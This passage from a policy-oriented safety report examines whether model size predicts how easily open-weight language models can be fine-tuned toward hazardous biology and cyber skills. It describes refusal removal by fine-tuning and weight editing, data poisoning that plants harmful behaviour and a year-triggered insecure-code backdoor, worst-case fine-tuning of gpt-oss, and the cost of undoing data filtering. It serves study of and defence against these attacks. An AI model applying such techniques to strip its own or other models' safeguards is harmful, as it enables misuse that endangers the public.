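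### Reinforcement learning

The best evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and measured the share of new problems that each model failed. Larger models failed fewer after the same number of training problems. For a given model, the share L followed

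log L = −k(N) × log D + E(N), with k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

where D is the amount of training data, E(N) sets the model's starting level, and k(N) is how fast it improves. K is the fastest possible rate, and a model with N₀ parameters improves at half that rate.

One of their fits gives K as 0.135 and N₀ as 11.5 billion. With these values, ten times as much data cuts the failures of a 7-billion-parameter model by about 11 per cent, those of a 32-billion-parameter model by 20 per cent and those of a 72-billion-parameter model by 24 per cent. Increasing model size from 7 to 70 billion parameters multiplies k by 2.3, but if the formula held beyond the sizes tested, increasing it from 70 to 700 billion would raise k by only about 15 per cent. On this evidence, a threshold set among the very largest models would separate models that learn at nearly the same rate.

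An alternative formula in the paper's appendix, which Tan and colleagues present as tentative, makes "fewer examples" harder to interpret. It estimates how much data each model needs for half of the improvement it can eventually make. For models between 3 and 72 billion parameters, the estimate ranged from about 3,600 to 5,900 training problems and did not fall steadily as size increased. The total improvement available grew from 0.07 for the 3-billion-parameter model to about 0.3 for the two largest. By this formula, the larger models reached a set score sooner because they started higher and had more to gain, not because they finished learning earlier.

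Small datasets can also be reused. With the total amount of training fixed, using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each 100 times caused overfitting, in which a model learns its training problems at the expense of new ones. Someone with only 2,000 suitable problems could therefore get much of the benefit of 50,000.

Training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests, but it barely changed scores in programming and science, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Reinforcement learning depends on the model already succeeding occasionally, so the experiment is more relevant to strengthening existing skills than to teaching new ones.

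### Examples and expense

A larger model can need fewer examples but more compute to fine-tune. Compute per token grows in proportion to model size, so a model ten times larger takes less compute only if it needs less than a tenth of the tokens. If the number of tokens needed is proportional to N^−s, where N is model size, then total compute is proportional to N^(1−s). The larger model therefore needs less data but more compute when s is between 0 and 1, and less of both when s is above 1.

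Zhang and colleagues' exponents for full fine-tuning put s, which is α/β, between 2.4 and 3.5, so their larger models come out ahead on both counts. But the opposite is easy to construct. Suppose that a 7-billion-parameter model needs 100 million tokens to reach a set score and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 40 million, which makes s about 0.4. The compute is

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

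for the smaller model and

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

for the larger. The larger model is easier to fine-tune if one counts tokens, and four times harder if one counts operations.

At the rental prices used earlier, the computation costs about $6 for the smaller model and $23 for the larger. The larger model needs 60 million fewer tokens for an extra $17.50, so it is cheaper overall if suitable text costs more than about 30 cents per million tokens. Text that experts have to write costs far more than that. If the text is free, the smaller model is cheaper. The smaller model also needs less memory. At two bytes per weight, its weights take up 14 gigabytes and the larger model's take up 140, before counting the additional memory that training needs.

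Tan and colleagues found that their 72-billion-parameter model did better than their 32-billion-parameter model after the same number of problems, but the smaller model led early in training when the two were compared at equal compute. The smaller model used less than half as much compute per token, so it could take more training steps. Generating attempts at the problems also takes compute in proportion to model size, so including it would not reverse the equal-compute comparison if the two models write answers of similar length.

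### What the laws hold constant

Each of these laws describes models with the same design and mix of pre-training data. In one experiment, Hernandez and colleagues replaced half of the pre-training text with code in languages other than Python. The exponent for model size stayed at 0.38, but k rose to 2.1 × 10⁵ and α fell to 0.096. With 300,000 characters of fine-tuning data, these figures give about 3.8 times as much effective data transferred as pre-training on text alone. To get the same gain from size, a model pre-trained only on text would have to be about 34 times larger (3.8^(1/0.38)).

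Model families also differ in reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama 3 models and found that the same type of formula fitted closely, but with different constants. Based on those constants, the 70-billion-parameter Llama improved with extra data only about as fast as a Qwen2.5 model with 24 to 28 billion parameters would. It also solved at most about 50 per cent of problems, compared with 59 per cent for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen needed a smaller change than Llama at every size, and suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training.

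That explanation limits how far the results apply to hazardous tasks (see "Tests of hazardous capability across model sizes"). Mathematics, translation and Python are common in pre-training data, but a developer may have removed a dangerous subject from the data altogether, and none of the laws has a term to account for such removal.

Zhang and colleagues pre-trained every English–German model on the same text, about 280 billion tokens, or around 280 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 18 for the largest. Their exponent for model size therefore combines the effect of having more parameters with the effect of having less text per parameter.

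## Tests of hazardous capability across model sizes

Larger models score higher on proxy tests of hazardous knowledge, and removing refusals takes little training at any model size. Much less evidence supports premise 3, that more capable models need less data to learn a hazardous skill. Studies that compare several sizes mostly measure a model's existing knowledge or how readily it misbehaves, and the most thorough attempt to add hazardous skill used only one model.

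### Removing refusals from Llama and Qwen models

The comparison with the widest range of model sizes is *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers removed refusals from five sizes of Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion. They used two methods from earlier research, a small amount of fine-tuning and a direct edit to the weights without training. They then multiplied the share of dangerous requests each model answered by its accuracy on harmless questions, as explained earlier.

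The harmless questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of nearly 4,000 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The researchers counted the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal could not hide its knowledge. To measure willingness to comply, they wrote a separate set of 1,111 dangerous requests with the help of another model.

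The table gives the biology results for Llama. The last two columns describe the models after fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples.

| Parameters | Dangerous requests answered, original | Dangerous requests answered, fine-tuned | Accuracy on harmless questions, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2% | 58% | 57% |
| 3 billion | 3% | 70% | 67% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 73% | 73% |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
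| 405 billion | 3% | 80% | 85% |

Removing refusals took little effort at every model size, and the larger models were more capable once their refusals were removed. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of its original value in all five models, so the fine-tuning exposed knowledge the models already had and added none. Someone could also remove the safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples weakened refusals too. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of answering from zero to between 74 and 86 per cent.

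The computing cost grows with model size but stays very low. If removing refusals takes 100,000 tokens, as in the hypothetical examples earlier, full fine-tuning at the same rental prices would cost about 34 cents for the 405-billion-parameter model and less than a tenth of a cent for the smallest. Memory is a bigger obstacle, and the FAR.AI team needed a special arrangement to fit the largest model on a server with eight H100 processors.

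Neither method was entirely reliable. The edit failed on the smallest Qwen model, and the team could not produce a good edited version of the largest Llama. CTC West Point, a research centre on terrorism, also describes refusal removal at the largest scales as uncertain and often damaging to the model. In the FAR.AI tests, though, fine-tuning damaged the small models most. The share of harmless trivia questions answered well fell from 80 to 58 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, but only from 97 to 92 per cent for the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

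Multiplying accuracy by the rate of answering, the last two columns of the table, gives 33 per cent for the smallest Llama and 68 per cent for the largest. Greater knowledge explains only part of this doubling, since accuracy rose by a factor of about 1.5 and the rate of answering by about 1.4. The edit makes differences in knowledge easier to see, because the edited 8- and 70-billion-parameter models answered almost all biology requests (98 and 99 per cent). Nearly all the remaining difference between them was in accuracy, which was 74 per cent for the smaller model and 82 per cent for the larger.

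In the Qwen family, the gap between the original and altered models also widened with size partly because the smaller models had less refusal to remove. The two smallest original models answered about three-quarters of the dangerous biology requests, while the two largest answered about a fifth. Fine-tuning reduced the smallest model's rate of answering from 74 to 51 per cent.

How often a model refuses at release depends heavily on its developer. Llama 3.1 70B answered 39 per cent of the biology requests in its original form, while Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of the same size, answered 18 per cent. *aiXamine* (2026) compared released models within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and found that safety behaviour levelled off at around 4 billion parameters. Beyond that, the developer's safety training mattered more than scale. A low refusal rate in a large model is therefore weak evidence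 about the effect of scale, and frequent refusals are a poor guide to what fine-tuning could uncover.

### Correcting the scores for guessing

The paper describes Llama's biology accuracy as ranging from around 55 to 85 per cent, although its detailed results give 57 for the smallest model. These percentages make the models look more alike than they are, because random guessing would score 25 per cent. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is

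p = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (p − 0.25)/0.75.

This correction lowers an accuracy of 55 per cent to 40, and 85 to 80. The largest model can therefore answer about twice as many questions without guessing as the smallest, though its uncorrected score is only about one and a half times as high. The correction is approximate, because a model that can rule out two wrong options will guess correctly half the time, and the formula counts some of those correct guesses as knowledge.

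The correction also makes the differences in the other subjects clearer. After fine-tuning, corrected accuracy more than triples between the smallest and largest Llama models, rising from 20 to 65 per cent in chemistry and from 13 to 49 per cent in computer security.

The increases are uneven, however. In biology, corrected accuracy rises by 21 points from 1 to 8 billion parameters, by 12 from 8 to 70 billion and by 4 from 70 to 405 billion. A size threshold between the two largest models would separate models with nearly the same biology score. The biology questions may be too easy to distinguish them, since the same increase in size adds 12 points in chemistry and 8 in computer security, where scores were lower.

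Size also predicts scores less well across model families than within them. Qwen2.5 72B has less than a fifth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, but scored within one point of it in both biology and computer security, and about nine points lower in chemistry. In computer security, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 53 per cent, much closer to the 70-billion-parameter Llama (56) than to the 8-billion-parameter Llama (44). Anyone who can choose which model to fine-tune can pick the family that is strongest in the relevant subject.

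Within each family, the larger models also took more compute to train. Meta trained the 8- and 405-billion-parameter models on similar amounts of text, so the larger one took roughly 50 times as much compute. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of parameter count from that of compute. The five Llama models also come from three successive releases, whose training differed in other ways.

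### Harmful behaviour learned from the same data

The FAR.AI team left the models' knowledge unchanged, so its results don't measure how quickly a model learns. An earlier study from the same organisation, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), came closer to measuring this. It fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on data in which at most 2 per cent of the examples were harmful. Depending on the experiment, the harmful examples showed a model complying with dangerous requests, expressing hostility to one politician, or writing insecure code whenever the prompt mentioned a certain year.

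After each pass through the data, they scored the model's bad behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score it had before fine-tuning. They then estimated how this increase varied with the logarithm of model size, comparing each model only with others in its series.

| Behaviour after five passes | Coefficient on log parameters | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answering dangerous requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
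| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Hidden insecure code | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a model ten times larger learned about 0.15 more of the first behaviour (0.063 × ln 10). Larger models also tended to learn more of the insecure-code behaviour, but that result could easily be chance.

Bowen and colleagues concluded that larger models learn harmful behaviour more quickly, but they compared scores after equal amounts of training and did not measure how many examples each model needed to reach a set score. For dangerous requests, the coefficient for model size was 0.037 after one pass through the training data and 0.062 after two, then stayed roughly level through the fifth. If small models were only slower to learn, they might start to catch up, although five passes may be too few to show it.

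The scoring also makes the result harder to interpret. For dangerous requests, the grader rated how specific and convincing each answer was, as well as whether the model refused. Once two models have stopped refusing, the one that writes better answers gets the higher score. Some of the apparent difference in learning may therefore be a difference in skill that existed before fine-tuning, as in the Llama results. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each example, or that their safety training may be easier to undo. They propose distinguishing these explanations by comparing how models of different sizes learn harmful and harmless behaviour.

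Larger versions of Google's Gemma 2 appeared less susceptible than smaller ones, the reverse of the overall trend. After a statistical correction for singling out an unusual series, the probability that the reversal was genuine was about 96 per cent for dangerous requests after five passes. The estimated coefficient was −0.063, compared with 0.063 overall. Google's use of distillation might explain the reversal, or the smallest Gemma 2 model might be unusually easy to corrupt. Without Gemma 2, the size trend becomes statistically significant in nearly every comparison, but leaving out a series because of its result would exaggerate how regular the trend is.

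The earlier evidence was also mixed. Bowen and colleagues cite a study of three models from the same series, with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In one experiment, the two larger models were much easier to corrupt than the smallest, but in the other, the largest was the most resistant.

There has been little direct replication since. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collected reported relationships between model size and various safety problems, and listed only the work by Bowen and colleagues as showing a size trend in harmful fine-tuning. Four other studies on the list found safeguards fragile but reported no trend. Across all the safety problems, most comparisons covered two to five model sizes within a single family.

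In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the severity of this effect, so size would account for about 45 per cent of the variation (0.67²). Only models above 200 billion parameters showed the effect consistently, and Bowen and colleagues tested none that large. Both studies measured changes in behaviour and did not test whether the models gained any hazardous skill.

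Canale also ran a pilot experiment in the opposite direction, fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to correct bad behaviour. The compute needed to correct risky statements about the model's own dispositions grew as N^0.48, where N is the parameter count. Compute per example grows roughly in proportion to N, so the number of examples needed would fall as N^−0.52. A model ten times larger would therefore need about 70 per cent fewer examples.

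For false answers, the compute needed hardly changed with model size, which implies that the number of examples needed fell about elevenfold for every tenfold increase in parameters. This reduction was much smaller when Canale set the target relative to each model's starting error. It also appeared to shrink at the larger sizes, as it did for ordinary tasks in the previous section. If the same pattern held for harmful training, it would take fewer examples to corrupt a larger model, but Canale does not claim this.

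### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b

Unlike these comparisons, OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b before its release in 2025 involved trying to add hazardous skill as well as remove refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker with technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning systems, the ability to collect specialised data, and at least a million dollars for computing. The attacker could not afford to train a comparable model from scratch, but this budget is still far larger than refusal removal requires.

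The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cyber operations. They compared it with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High risk level. In biology, they used a version of o3 without its usual refusals.

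Fine-tuning substantially improved the model's biology scores. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20 per cent. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, despite extra training on that task. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average.

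Fine-tuning did little to improve the model's performance in cyber operations. Its score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by no more than the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat it on every cyber test. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many connected steps, every model failed every time unless it received hints. Other methods, including supervised fine-tuning, added at most four percentage points. Repeated attempts would help, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set.

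Most of the biology gain came from ending refusals and from better use of a web browser, neither of which could help much with the cyber tasks. The original model never refused those tasks, and browsing produced useful information only 4 per cent of the time. The model mostly failed the cyber tasks because of general weaknesses: it managed time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early.

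The biology result therefore came largely from eliciting knowledge the model already had or could look up, much as in the Llama tests. The cyber result suggests that weak general ability can limit what specialised training achieves. If scale improves general ability, fine-tuning should be able to take larger models further in cyber operations. This is a reasonable inference from how one model failed, but OpenAI did not test a second model size.

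OpenAI released a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, at the same time, but the researchers set it aside to concentrate on the more capable one. That makes sense for estimating the worst case, but fine-tuning both models in the same way would have given at least one direct comparison of hazardous fine-tuning at two sizes.

The comparison with other open-weight models is also uneven. OpenAI did not fine-tune the three rivals or give them the same tools, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. If an unmodified rival matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss, the rival is probably the better starting point for an attacker. Where gpt-oss scored higher, as it did on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, the extra training might account for some of the difference. But the released version also led on that test, which suggests that some of the advantage did not come from the extra training.

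OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that their training data were small and incomplete, that more elaborate tools might have raised the scores, and that further pre-training might restore biological knowledge that the developers had reduced (see "Models of equal size that differ in what they can be taught"). They also warn that even small open models may eventually reach the High level if capabilities keep improving at a similar pace.

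### METR's review

Before OpenAI ran the final experiments, it asked METR and other outside reviewers to look for weaknesses in the method. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR could suggest only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether releasing it was wise.

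METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI said it had incorporated nine of the 17, while the counts in METR's summary add up to eight. METR considered five of the urgent recommendations done and the sixth partly done. OpenAI was less responsive to METR's six requests for more testing, adopting only two.

One of METR's urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 still fell short of the expert baseline. METR wanted OpenAI to check the test further and to use training data that resembled it more closely. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

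METR judged that OpenAI had only partly followed one recommendation, to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, registered in advance, which it did not share. Outsiders can therefore compare gpt-oss with o3, but they cannot check how far either model is from the level that would have affected the decision to release.

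METR also notes that the assumed attacker leaves out some plausible cases. For instance, a biology company might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and then publish the new weights. Someone with few resources could then build on that improved checkpoint at low cost, because the company had already paid for most of the training. No estimate based on the original checkpoint would account for this.

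### Tests of open-weight models in 2026

Several organisations tested newer open-weight models in 2026, mostly in the form their developers released. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

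On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked cyber skill or because they could not sustain a long plan, a general weakness that also limited gpt-oss.

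Safeguards made little difference to the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, so the testers repeated the request a few times. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from either model, so it says its results are probably slight underestimates. The gap between open and closed models therefore reflects what people can do with the published files as they are, and fine-tuning could only narrow it.

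The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) obtained similar results. It found GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall capability and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber skill, which suggests the model was slightly more advanced in this hazardous field than in general. CAISI had earlier placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models overall. It tested GLM-5.2's safeguards by trying to get around refusals with prompts alone, and notes that anyone running the model themselves can circumvent the safeguards.

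Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* placed GLM-5.2 in a similar range to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The model solved none of the problems in two sets of long tasks, although it often completed the early stages of an attack. The non-profit SaferAI tested the model's biology and cyber skills. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The model also refused none of the hazardous tasks, so removing refusals would take no effort, whatever the model's size.

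Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had trained it specifically for cybersecurity and would delay publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The model has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is less than a sixth of the 2 trillion that would trigger the parameter condition in China's draft export controls. Developers can therefore produce models with strong cyber skill well below such a threshold by training for it.

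The table separates the tests by what the researchers did to the models.

| Test | Models | State of the models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Safety Gap Toolkit* | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, ten sizes | Refusals removed | Biology, chemistry, cyber |
| Bowen and colleagues | 24 models in eight series | Fine-tuned on partly harmful data | Harmful behaviour |
| *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* | gpt-oss-120b | Refusals removed; trained for hazardous skill | Biology, cyber |
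| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | As released | Cyber |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | As released | General capability, cyber |
| Irregular | GLM-5.2 | As released | Cyber |
| SaferAI, reported by The Next Web | GLM-5.2 | As released | Biology, cyber |

Researchers have also fine-tuned open-weight biology models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes BioRiskEval, a test designed for models such as Evo 2. A group including researchers from Princeton and SecureBio found that common techniques could recover harmful knowledge that developers had tried to keep out. The Llama and Qwen comparisons don't cover these specialised models, and a trend in general language models may not apply to them.

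### The missing comparison

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers should have to test a model under hostile fine-tuning before publishing its weights, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst it could do. The 2026 results for GLM-5.2 are such lower bounds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

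To test premise 3, researchers would need to give the same hazardous training to several sizes of one model family, which none of the tests in the table does. They would start with models that lack the skill, vary the amount of fine-tuning data, and record how much fine-tuning each model needs and the highest performance it reaches. To avoid creating a dangerous model, they could instead use a harmless branch of science that the developer had left out of pre-training.

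A harmless substitute would still leave some doubt, because multiple-choice biology questions mostly test recall, whereas causing harm could also depend on practical laboratory skill. In the OpenAI results, a model did well on written questions but fell short of experts at finding errors in procedures. Larger models might learn facts from fewer examples without gaining the same advantage in practical troubleshooting. An experiment would have to measure both recall and practical skill to show whether a single threshold could cover them.

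## Models of equal size that differ in what they can be taught

According to premise 4, differences in training data and method are too small to upset an ordering of models by size or compute. Researchers have tested this with language models and with models of protein sequences, in each case training several that matched in size and compute and differed only in their data. In both cases, leaving a subject out of the data greatly reduced what the model knew about it, and restoring that knowledge took far more training than removing refusals does. The computing for this still cost under a hundred dollars, by one group's estimates.

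### A language model without dual-use biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using the same architecture and 550 billion tokens of text for each. They trained the baseline model on all the available text. For the others, they first removed documents about dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. They then repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

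The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9 per cent in a final stage of more specialised text. A milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents from the final stage and removed only those that actually dealt with the subject, about 5 per cent. Filtering increased training compute by less than 1 per cent.

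The team measured the models' knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test described in the previous section. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on these questions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so the team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate version, the team gave the model each option separately and compared the probabilities it assigned to them.

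On the version without visible options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the baseline but above models given the best existing safeguards after pre-training. The team saw no decline in tests of common sense, reading comprehension, or general knowledge outside biology.

The baseline model was not strong in biology either. The team trained its models only until they could score about 50 per cent on the full set of WMDP biology questions. The 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 57 per cent in the FAR.AI tests, although it has only about a seventh as many parameters as the team's models. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a weak model from acquiring modest knowledge, which may be easier than keeping a strong model from acquiring extensive knowledge.

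The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than any of the alternatives, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly weakened the safeguards added to other models after pre-training. Those safeguards apparently only suppressed a skill the models still had, which a filtered model would have to learn.

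It is less clear how much fine-tuning would fully undo the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant up to 10,000 steps. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the same experiment as showing that 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance. They estimate that one such run takes about ten hours on a single H200 processor and costs about $50. The formula for training compute gives about $18 at the lower rental prices used earlier. Even if full recovery took ten times as much training, the computation would cost no more than $500.

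The compute required would therefore not stop any attacker. The filter protects a model mainly because an attacker must find or assemble hundreds of millions of tokens of suitable text and know how to train on it. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes a suitable dataset already exists.

Filtering also failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. The filtered models then did well, as the baseline did, because they could still understand and use facts they lacked. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, prevented models from using the abstracts in this way, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection. But no model withstood being fine-tuned and then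 given the abstract with each question.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may add little, because a person who can find the right passage can also read it unaided. This is a fair point about a single abstract, but it is less reassuring about stronger models that can search for and compare many papers on their own.

The team also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents with false information about the subject. At best, this made the models slightly slower to relearn the facts, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised their scores. The team suspects that even false text made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions.

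### Why a threshold can't separate these models

All of these models have the same parameter count, and each took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train by the earlier estimate. A rule based only on size and compute must therefore treat them the same, whatever its threshold. If a regulator also counted the compute spent on filtering, the filtered models would be slightly above the baseline, and a threshold between them would cover the safer filtered models but miss the more dangerous baseline.

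Adjusting compute for better algorithms, as some company policies did, would not distinguish these models, because they perform about equally well at everything except the missing subject. To tell them apart, a regulator would have to learn what the developer had removed or test the models on that subject, preferably after fine-tuning.

This answers the question for models with the same size and compute, but a threshold has to work across models of different sizes. It could still be useful if a tenfold increase in size mattered more than any likely difference in data. Judging that requires expressing the effect of filtering in the same units as size or compute.

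### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026) made that conversion in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove knowledge of medicine while preserving knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous skills.

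Removing whole documents discards the harmless parts of medical articles and leaves medical sentences in news reports. Rathi and Radford instead trained a small classifier to label each token using the words on both sides of it, since a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They either replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker or kept them in the text without training the model to predict them. Filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability.

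They expressed the result as lost compute. Suppose a filtered model took C_filtered operations to train and has a certain loss on medical text. If an ordinary model would reach the same loss with only C_ordinary operations, then

slowdown = C_filtered / C_ordinary.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold from removing documents and over 7,000-fold from replacing tokens. The slowdown grew with model size under both methods, because ordinary models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones did.

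These figures can be converted into model sizes. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1.8 billion parameters trains on 36 billion tokens and takes

6 × (1.8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

A thirtieth of that compute would train an ordinary model with about 330 million parameters, and a seven-thousandth would train one with about 22 million. In medicine, document filtering therefore made the largest model equivalent to an ordinary one about five times smaller, and token filtering made it equivalent to one about eighty times smaller. A threshold of one billion parameters would cover both filtered models but not an ordinary model with 500 million parameters, which would have more medical knowledge than either.

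The smaller figure is more reliable, because the 7,000-fold slowdown seems to depend on extrapolating the trend for ordinary models below 61 million parameters, the size of the smallest model Rathi and Radford report training. Either figure puts premise 4 in doubt for a subject that a developer has deliberately removed.

The effect also depends on how well the filter works. When Rathi and Radford randomly changed some of the classifier's labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter filter could make up for a poor classifier, especially in larger models, but it removed more useful text and reduced performance on other subjects.

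They warn that the trend could reverse at larger scales, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that a filter misses or from a handful of documents in its prompt. Their largest model was small by current standards, and they recommend extending the experiments beyond 7 billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text until they matched ordinary models of the same size. They compared this with fine-tuning an unfiltered model that had undergone unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pre-training. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token replacement took 13 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found over their own post-training safeguards. The two teams used different subjects,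 models and safeguards, and Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical text while O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers. The gap between their results is a reason not to treat tenfold resistance as a general property of document filtering.

Larger models needed less fine-tuning to undo filtering, as a share of their pre-training compute, but this doesn't by itself mean that they need less data. Pre-training compute grows as the square of model size when the number of tokens per parameter is fixed. A model ten times larger therefore takes a hundred times as much compute to pre-train, but only ten times as much to process each fine-tuning token. If its fine-tuning share were a tenth of the smaller model's, it would need the same number of fine-tuning tokens.

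### Halving the biology data in gpt-oss

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss-120b seem to suggest the opposite. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half before pre-training the model. It did not do this for o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores on general tests of science and mathematics. OpenAI trained both models on the same data to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but gpt-oss-120b's biology scores were about what one would expect from its general ability.

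The simplest explanation is that important facts tend to appear in many documents, so half of a large body of text still contains most of them. Scaling laws also predict that halving the text only slightly increases error. If avoidable error on a subject is proportional to D^−0.15, where D is the amount of text on that subject, halving the text raises the error by 11 per cent, since 2^0.15 ≈ 1.11, while cutting it to a hundredth doubles the error. The exponent comes from one of the translation experiments described earlier and is only illustrative. An 11 per cent increase could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of two different models.

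These two models were also not a matched pair. OpenAI has not published the size or training compute of o4-mini, and similar scores on general tests do not guarantee that the models could learn biology equally well. The company had removed some hazardous text from the gpt-oss data with filters it first built for GPT-4o. The comparison with o4-mini was about the halving, so it doesn't show what effect those filters had.

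OpenAI concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains in safety, but that attackers might not gain much either by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The second conclusion follows if the model had lost little knowledge to filtering. The first is too broad if it is meant to apply to all filtering, because OpenAI reduced the amount of biology text, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a whole subject. A developer that says it "filtered" its data could mean either, and how much an outsider must teach the model depends heavily on which it did.

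### Qwen and Llama under reinforcement learning

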